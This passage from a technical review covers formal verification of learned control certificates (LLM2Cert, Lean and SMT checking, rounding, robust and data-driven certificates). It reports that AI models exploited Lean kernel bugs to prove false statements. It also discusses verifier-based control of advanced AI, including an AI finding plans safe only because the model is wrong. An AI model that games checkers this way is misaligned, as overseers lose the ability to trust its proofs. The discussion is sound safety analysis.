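Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on DynaCertBench, a benchmark of 105 systems. They built the benchmark by reducing 233 published examples to 80 distinct ones, extending some of these to make 11 more, and constructing 14 new systems with five to ten state variables.

| Configuration | From the literature (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
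| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full system | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

Cao and colleagues reconstructed the first row by counting the successful full runs that needed no feedback, rather than by running a separate experiment. The row includes both verifiers, so it can exceed the rows for SMT and Lean alone. The success rate is lower on the new systems, but these also have more state variables, so the results don't show how much the model benefited from seeing published examples in training.

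For the 81 verified systems there were 296 obligations. SMT solvers proved 253, and the other 43 went to Lean. Cao and colleagues then gave each verifier the same 81 certificates, with up to 15 minutes per obligation:

| Certificates for | SMT alone | Lean alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 polynomial systems | 41 | 30 | 41 |
| 40 non-polynomial systems | 18 | 34 | 40 |

The last column is complete because the table includes only certificates that the full system had already verified. The other columns show that Lean verifies no additional certificates for the polynomial systems but many for the others. Raising the solvers' time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes per obligation increased the number of certificates they verified only from 58 to 59. Lean averaged almost ten minutes per verified certificate, compared with about four seconds for SMT, so a short overall deadline favours the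 solvers.

Detailed error messages also help the model repair proofs. In a test on 26 failed Lean proofs, the model repaired only one when the only feedback was that the proof had failed, and 17 when it received the raw compiler output. It repaired 21 when the program also classified the error, showed what remained to be proved and searched the library for relevant lemmas.

Of the 24 unverified systems, ten ran out of time in Lean, and six never produced a readable candidate before the deadline.

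### Relaxed and exact conditions

Many earlier proofs leave out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium or accept a numerical tolerance. DynaCertBench restores the original conditions. Cao and colleagues ran five earlier pipelines on the systems each supports and then checked their successful certificates again without the relaxations:

| Earlier pipeline | Systems supported | Verified on its own terms | Confirmed under exact conditions | Verified by LLM2Cert |
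|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials found with Z3 | 8 | 0 | – | 8 |
| Fossil 2.0 | 49 | 8 | 5 | 38 |
| Neural barriers with bound propagation | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Formulas from reinforcement learning | 7 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Polynomial networks with sum-of-squares checks | 8 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| At least one of the five | 51 | 19 | 11 | 40 |

Eight of the 19 certificates failed the stricter check, but they aren't necessarily false. Four ended in "δ-sat", and the other four failed a stricter sum-of-squares test. Changing the definition of "verified" can therefore cut the count of such systems by almost half.

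All pipelines had 40 minutes per system, which favoured LLM2Cert because its model was trained beforehand, while the neural pipelines had to train a new network in that time. Fossil succeeded on only eight of the 49 systems despite its high success rate on its own benchmarks, so its settings may have affected the comparison. The earlier pipelines also verified two systems that LLM2Cert left unresolved. LLM2Cert accepts any valid region, however small, whereas many neural methods try to enlarge theirs.

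### What a small kernel adds to trust

An SMT solver's "unsat" is only as reliable as the program that returns it. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026) reports that Z3 and cvc5 each have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and that nobody has formally verified either. Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. A comparatively small program, the kernel, checks every step of the finished proof against the rules of logic. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it.

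The kernel can also check the theorems behind the certificates. Cao and colleagues proved in Lean that their certificate conditions imply stability or safety, which rules out mistakes like the non-strict barrier condition that accepts B = x³. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) is building a general library of such results for continuous, discrete and hybrid systems.

However, most of LLM2Cert's obligations never reach the kernel. It accepts a solver's "unsat" answer without a proof for 253 of the 296 obligations, and 52 of the 81 certificates rely on solvers for every obligation that went through the router. In these cases, one has to trust both the solver and the code that translates the formulas for it. Having solvers produce proofs that a separate program can check would reduce this dependence, and dReal can already do so.

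Kernels have bugs too. In July, version 4.32.2 fixed an error that let the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false, according to the release notes of Lean (2026). The error came to light through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, according to an article by the developers that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. LLM2Cert used version 4.32.2. But in August, Lean 4.33.1 fixed further errors, including two that OpenAI's internal models had exploited to prove false statements, and the developers urged users of all earlier versions to upgrade.

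Those exploits relied on specially constructed definitions. LLM2Cert's model works with fixed definitions and ordinary inequalities, so it is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident. The risk is greater when training rewards a model for every proof that Lean accepts. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on a bug in an older version of Lean. The paper also warns about native_decide, a Lean command that requires trusting the whole compiler as well as the kernel. LLM2Cert's axiom check rejects proofs that use this command.

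A second, independently written kernel provides further but incomplete protection. The checker nanoda caught both exploits of one of the August bugs but accepted a false proof based on the other bug. Rechecking LLM2Cert's accepted Lean proofs with several kernels would still be sensible, since checking a finished proof usually takes far less time than finding it.

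## What a certificate guarantees and how it can fail

When a verifier reports "proved", certain inequalities hold for certain formulas. To conclude from this that a drone is safe, an engineer needs five things to be true:

1. The inequalities imply the property.
2. The verifier checked exactly those inequalities, at every state the theorem requires.
3. The verifier's code and arithmetic are correct.
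4. The formulas describe the real drone, including the software that runs its controller.
5. The property is what people want from the drone.

The non-strict barrier condition that accepts B = x³ violates the first requirement. A single Lean proof of the theorem rules out this kind of mistake for every system. Certificates more often fail the second requirement. When Cao and colleagues restored the exact conditions, 8 of 19 certificates from earlier pipelines did not pass.

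The fifth can fail even if everything else is right. The proof for the quadrotor with a lidar covers its height and tilt but not its sideways position, so the quadrotor could satisfy the proved property and still drift into a wall. An engineer has to notice the omission and add the wall to the unsafe states, because the verifier checks only the property it is given.

### Mistakes in the set-up

The flawed proof for the six-dimensional aircraft shows how a correct solver can produce a wrong result. The code tested the smallest of the six coordinates instead of the largest, so the check skipped 47% of the box. A more powerful solver would not have helped, because the solver never received the skipped states. Drawing a hundred random states and counting how many the check skipped would have exposed the error. Correct code would almost always skip none, while the faulty code would have skipped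 about 47.

A controller can also fail to hold the system at its target. Li and colleagues found this error in the path-following code of Chang and colleagues and in controllers that Jiarui Wang and Mahyar Fazlyab released for their actor-critic method. Wang and Fazlyab's controller for the double integrator, a mass on a frictionless line, outputs 0.3733 at the target instead of 0, so a mass at rest there accelerates away.

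The decrease condition fails in such a case, but perhaps only near the target. For example, with V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², V' is about 0.37x₁ at states (x₁, 0) with small positive x₁, so V rises there. A check that excludes a neighbourhood of the target can miss this. Evaluating the closed loop once at the target before verification would reveal the error.

### Rounding in the verifier

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, and a verifier that ignores the resulting errors can accept a false candidate. In sum-of-squares programming, for example, the solver returns a matrix Q intended to satisfy p(x) = zᵀQz, but the coefficients of the two sides match only approximately.

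A check on the smallest eigenvalue of Q can turn this approximate answer into a proof. Let r be the largest error in any coefficient. Changing each entry of Q by at most r is enough to correct the errors. If Q has N rows, these changes lower its smallest eigenvalue by at most N·r. So if that eigenvalue was at least N·r before the changes, the corrected matrix is positive semidefinite, and p is exactly a sum of squares.

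For the damped oscillator with V = x₁² + 0.8x₁x₂ + x₂², Q has two rows and a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.55. This is far above the 0.000002 required when r = 10⁻⁶, so the proof is safe. At the same r, a full matrix with 5,456 rows, as in the neural-controller example of Detailleur and colleagues, would need a smallest eigenvalue of at least 0.0055. Larger problems therefore need a larger margin. The proof also requires a bound on the eigenvalue itself, computed with exact or interval arithmetic.

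Network verifiers have the same weakness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors led two of them, MIPVerify and CROWN, to accept false claims about image classifiers. MIPVerify is a mixed-integer verifier that is exact in theory, and CROWN is the bound-propagation method that alpha-beta-CROWN builds on. Bound propagation can avoid the problem by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which makes the bounds slightly looser but keeps them valid.

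Ordinary programming errors are harder to rule out. Standard benchmarks rarely expose them on difficult problems, because nobody knows the right answer. A soundness benchmark instead uses networks with a planted counterexample, trained so that a gradient search is unlikely to find it. Any verifier that returns "proved" for such a network has a bug. In control, an unstable system can serve the same purpose. In the system x' = x, no state other than the origin converges to the origin, so a pipeline that certifies a larger region of attraction has an error in its set-up or its solver.

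### Rounding in the deployed controller

Even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly usually proves a property of an ideal network that computes with real numbers, while the network on the drone rounds after every operation. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes out as 0, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order on different machines, or from one run to the next.

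Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that bounds on the ideal network need not hold for the deployed one. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision and order of the operations, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed outputs. These networks were designed to make verifiers fail, so a controller trained in the usual way is unlikely to behave like this. The result matters most when someone verifies a network from an untrusted source.

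There are three ways to close the gap. The first is to use whole-number arithmetic, which avoids unexpected rounding, as in the circuit proofs of Giacobbe and colleagues. Jia and Rinard also recommend this for networks in general. The second is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies general software verifiers and notes that they scale poorly to large networks. Many certified controllers have only two or three layers of eight units, so these verifiers may be able to handle them. The third is to bound the rounding error and treat it as a small disturbance, which requires a certificate that tolerates disturbances.

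### From the verified network to the running one

The verifier usually reads an exported file rather than the program that trained the network, and the export can change the network's behaviour. Suppose a controller divides each sensor reading by a constant before passing it to the network. If the exported file omits this step, the verifier may correctly prove the stability of a different controller from the one that will be used.

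*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by defining the network once, inside the proof assistant Lean. Execution, gradient computation and bound propagation all use the same computation graph. Lean can interpret this graph with real numbers for a proof, with 32-bit floating-point numbers to study rounding, or with intervals to compute bounds.

A large outside verifier can still do the computationally heavy search and return its bounds as a certificate. Lean checks the bounds against the graph, so an error in the outside program can't produce a false proof. The verifier is then an untrusted proposer whose output Lean checks, just as the learner is an untrusted proposer whose output the verifier checks.

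George and colleagues state explicitly that the proof does not cover the routines that run on graphics processors, so these must still be trusted. Checking could also take a long time for the largest control problems. The planar quadrotor proof with relaxed clipping used 2.6 billion boxes. At an assumed rate of a thousand boxes per second, Lean would need about a month to check them.

### Certificates that tolerate model error

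A drone's mass, motors and surroundings never match its equations exactly. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, therefore strengthen the certificate that Mandal and colleagues used for spacecraft docking. The original requires V to fall by at least ε from each state outside the goal to the next state that the model predicts. The robust version requires

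V(x) − V(y) ≥ ε

for every state y within a distance δ of the prediction. The real system may then deviate from the model by up to δ at every step, in a different direction each time, and still reach the goal without entering an unsafe state. The proof is the same as before, because V falls whichever y occurs.

An ordinary certificate already has some of this robustness. If V falls by at least m in each predicted step and has Lipschitz constant L, a deviation of δ from the predicted state can raise V by at most Lδ. V still falls by at least m − Lδ, so the certificate still holds for any δ below m/L. For example, if a system moves from x to 0.9x, with V = |x| and the goal |x| ≤ 0.5, then V falls by at least 0.05 per step outside the goal. Since L = 1, the certificate still holds for any error below 0.05 per step.

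Wang and colleagues compared three ways to enlarge δ during training. The first searches around each predicted state for the point where V is highest and trains on that. The second requires V to fall by an extra Lδ at the sampled states. The third penalises networks whose Lipschitz constant exceeds a limit, and lowers the limit until training fails. After training, the verifier Marabou found the largest δ for which it could prove the robust conditions, measured as the error in each coordinate:

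| Training method | Pendulum | Spacecraft docking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0015 | 0.0094 |
| Search for the worst nearby state | 0.0078 | 0.0131 |
| Larger required fall | 0.0033 | 0.0156 |
| Limit on the Lipschitz constant | 0.0084 | 0.0172 |

The best pendulum result is 5.6 times the standard one. The abstract's "4.6 times" is the increase over the baseline.

The direct check by Marabou matters because the formula m/L does not strictly apply to these certificates. As in the earlier docking work, V has fixed values in the goal and the unsafe region, so it jumps at their edges. If the model predicts a state just inside the goal and the spacecraft ends up just outside, V can be far higher than predicted. The formula is also cautious. For the best docking network, it would give a δ of 0.005, less than a third of the value Marabou proved.

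Simulations suggest that the extra training helps beyond the certified range. When an adversary chose errors of up to 0.03 at each step, the standard docking controller succeeded in 41% of runs, while the two methods based on the Lipschitz constant succeeded in all of them. With random errors of up to 0.05, every controller succeeded every time, so testing with random errors alone would not have shown this difference.

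The two systems have only two and four state variables. Wang and colleagues leave sensor errors and deviations in the controller's output to future work. Their certificate can still cover such errors if someone proves that their combined effect on the next state never exceeds δ. That proof needs measurements of the real system, which a verifier can't supply.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a related certificate that limits how strongly a disturbance can affect performance. In its pendulum example, where the disturbance is at most 10% of the motor's limit, training the controller and certificate together gave a verified region with 78 times the volume of one from a standard convex method. Most of this gain came from the verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, which proved a region about 51 times as large as the convex method's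 without any training, and training then increased that volume by a factor of 1.5.

### When data replace the model

When a system has no known equations, only recordings of its behaviour, the verifier has no formula to check, and the guarantee depends on what the data represent.

In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) start the system from N random initial states, record each trajectory for a fixed number of steps, and train a network on the recordings. They also track a subset of C trajectories that would have produced the same certificate on their own. If C is small, most of the trajectories were consistent with the certificate without influencing it, which is evidence that new trajectories will be consistent with it too.

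Their theorem gives a bound ε that depends on N, C and the chosen confidence. For example, with 99% confidence over the random choice of the N trajectories, a new trajectory from the same distribution violates the certificate's conditions with probability at most ε. The same ε bounds the probability that it violates the safety property itself. The bound is always at least C/N, so if 50 of 1,000 trajectories shaped the certificate, ε is at least 5%. If training can't satisfy the conditions on some trajectories, the method can discard them, but they still count towards C, which raises ε.

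Testing the system directly can give a tighter guarantee than the certificate does. For 1,000 trajectories and 99% confidence, ε is about 0.7% at best, when C = 0. Running the system from 1,000 fresh random states gives a bound of 0.46% without a certificate, if every trajectory is safe. Rickard and colleagues acknowledge that one can test the property directly, and see the certificate as a step towards designing controllers. One advantage of their method is that it uses the same trajectories for training and for the guarantee.

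The conformal-prediction bound of Binny and colleagues applies to a new random state, not a whole new trajectory. This is a weaker safety guarantee, because a trajectory passes through many states. If 0.1% of states failed and a trajectory visited 1,000 independent random states, it would avoid failure only 37% of the time. Real trajectories don't visit states independently, so the true figure could be much better or much worse. The guarantee also covers only the network that generates the robot's motion, not the separate controller that makes the arm follow it.

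Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, obtain a guarantee for all states from a single trajectory, with no probability involved. They assume that the next state is a weighted sum of known terms with unknown weights. Suppose the terms are x and x³, and the recorded trajectory goes from 1 to 0.4 to 0.1936. The two steps give two equations for the weights:

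a + b = 0.4 and 0.4a + 0.064b = 0.1936.

The only solution is a = 0.5 and b = −0.1, so the data determine the system exactly, and an SMT solver can check a certificate for it as usual. With more terms, the recording must contain at least as many steps as terms, and the equations must be independent.

The guarantee depends on a correct list of terms and noise-free measurements. If the list contained x² instead of x³, the same data would give the weights 0.54 and −0.14, which fit both recorded steps perfectly. At x = 3 this model predicts 0.36, but the real next state is −1.2. The verifier could then prove the wrong system safe. A third recorded step would expose the error, because the model predicts 0.0993 and the system moves to 0.0961. It is therefore worth recording more steps than the method needs.

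The k-inductive part of the method relaxes the barrier condition by letting B rise for up to k − 1 steps, by at most ε each time, if after k steps it is no higher than at the start. The unsafe states must then satisfy B > (k − 1)ε. For example, suppose each step maps (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, x₁/4), and let B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1. One step from (0, 1) raises B from 0 to 1, so the ordinary condition fails. But two steps halve both coordinates, so with k = 2 and ε = 1 this B proves safety if every unsafe state has B > 1.

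| Method | What the guarantee covers | Probability | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickard and colleagues | a new trajectory of limited length | over random starting states, with a confidence level for the data | new trajectories come from the same distribution |
| Binny and colleagues | a new state | over random states, with a confidence level for the data | someone can evaluate the dynamics at any state |
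| Wooding and colleagues | every state in the domain | none | noise-free data and a complete list of terms |

The best row depends on the system. For a robot in varying conditions, an accurate probability is more useful than an exact proof from false assumptions. The exact approach makes better use of the data when the physics is well understood and only a few constants are unknown.

### Checking during operation

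Conditions can change after the proof, for example when a drone picks up a load. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) adapt a control barrier function in flight. A network learns the disturbance from incoming data, and conformal prediction estimates the network's possible error. The controller is more conservative while this uncertainty is high and becomes less so as data accumulate. The guarantee is a bound on probability, although the abstract describes it as safety at all times, and it assumes that the system and its trajectory change smoothly enough.

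The run-time monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* can detect an incorrect certificate as well as an approaching safety violation. Its guarantee ends at its prediction horizon, so each check has to finish before the system leaves the region that the previous check covered, or the system will be running without a proof.

With a robust certificate, the drone's computer can also monitor the model by comparing the predicted state with the observed one at each step. If they differ by more than δ, after allowing for sensor error, the certificate no longer applies and a backup controller should take over. This check detects a wrong model only after a deviation has occurred, so the backup must be able to keep the drone safe starting from the state it has reached by then.

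### A proposal for advanced AI systems

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose the same division of labour for AI systems in general. Their framework combines a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the specification holds in the model. The AI is the learner. Its users don't have to trust it, even if it is far more capable than they are, because they act only on proposals that pass the verifier's check. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach.

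The main objection is that the world model and the specification are harder to get right than the proof. Language models already write many of the proofs in this field, but a proof is only as reliable as the model and specification it assumes. A planar quadrotor can be described with six state variables and well-known physics, but nobody has equations with a proven error bound for how people react to an AI that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts. "Harm" is also much harder to define than a distance to a wall. A capable AI could make matters worse by finding plans that are safe in the model only because the model is wrong, just as a learner trained on a verifier's bounds tends to find any errors in them.

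Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete or certain. It can include a range of possibilities, and the verifier can then bound the probability of harm instead of proving that harm is impossible. Because the model and specification are explicit, outside experts can inspect and criticise them before anyone relies on the result. AI systems can help write both. Monitors can also switch to a simpler, safer system when observations contradict the model.

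This reply is convincing for an AI that acts through a narrow channel, such as a controller for part of a power grid or a program that designs circuits. Engineers in these areas already have models and specifications, and they can measure how far reality departs from them. The reply is much less convincing for a general assistant. A range of possibilities protects people only if it includes what actually happens, and inspectors have to notice what is missing for inspection to help. In the aircraft example, the specification of the region fitted on one line, yet the published result was still based on the wrong region.
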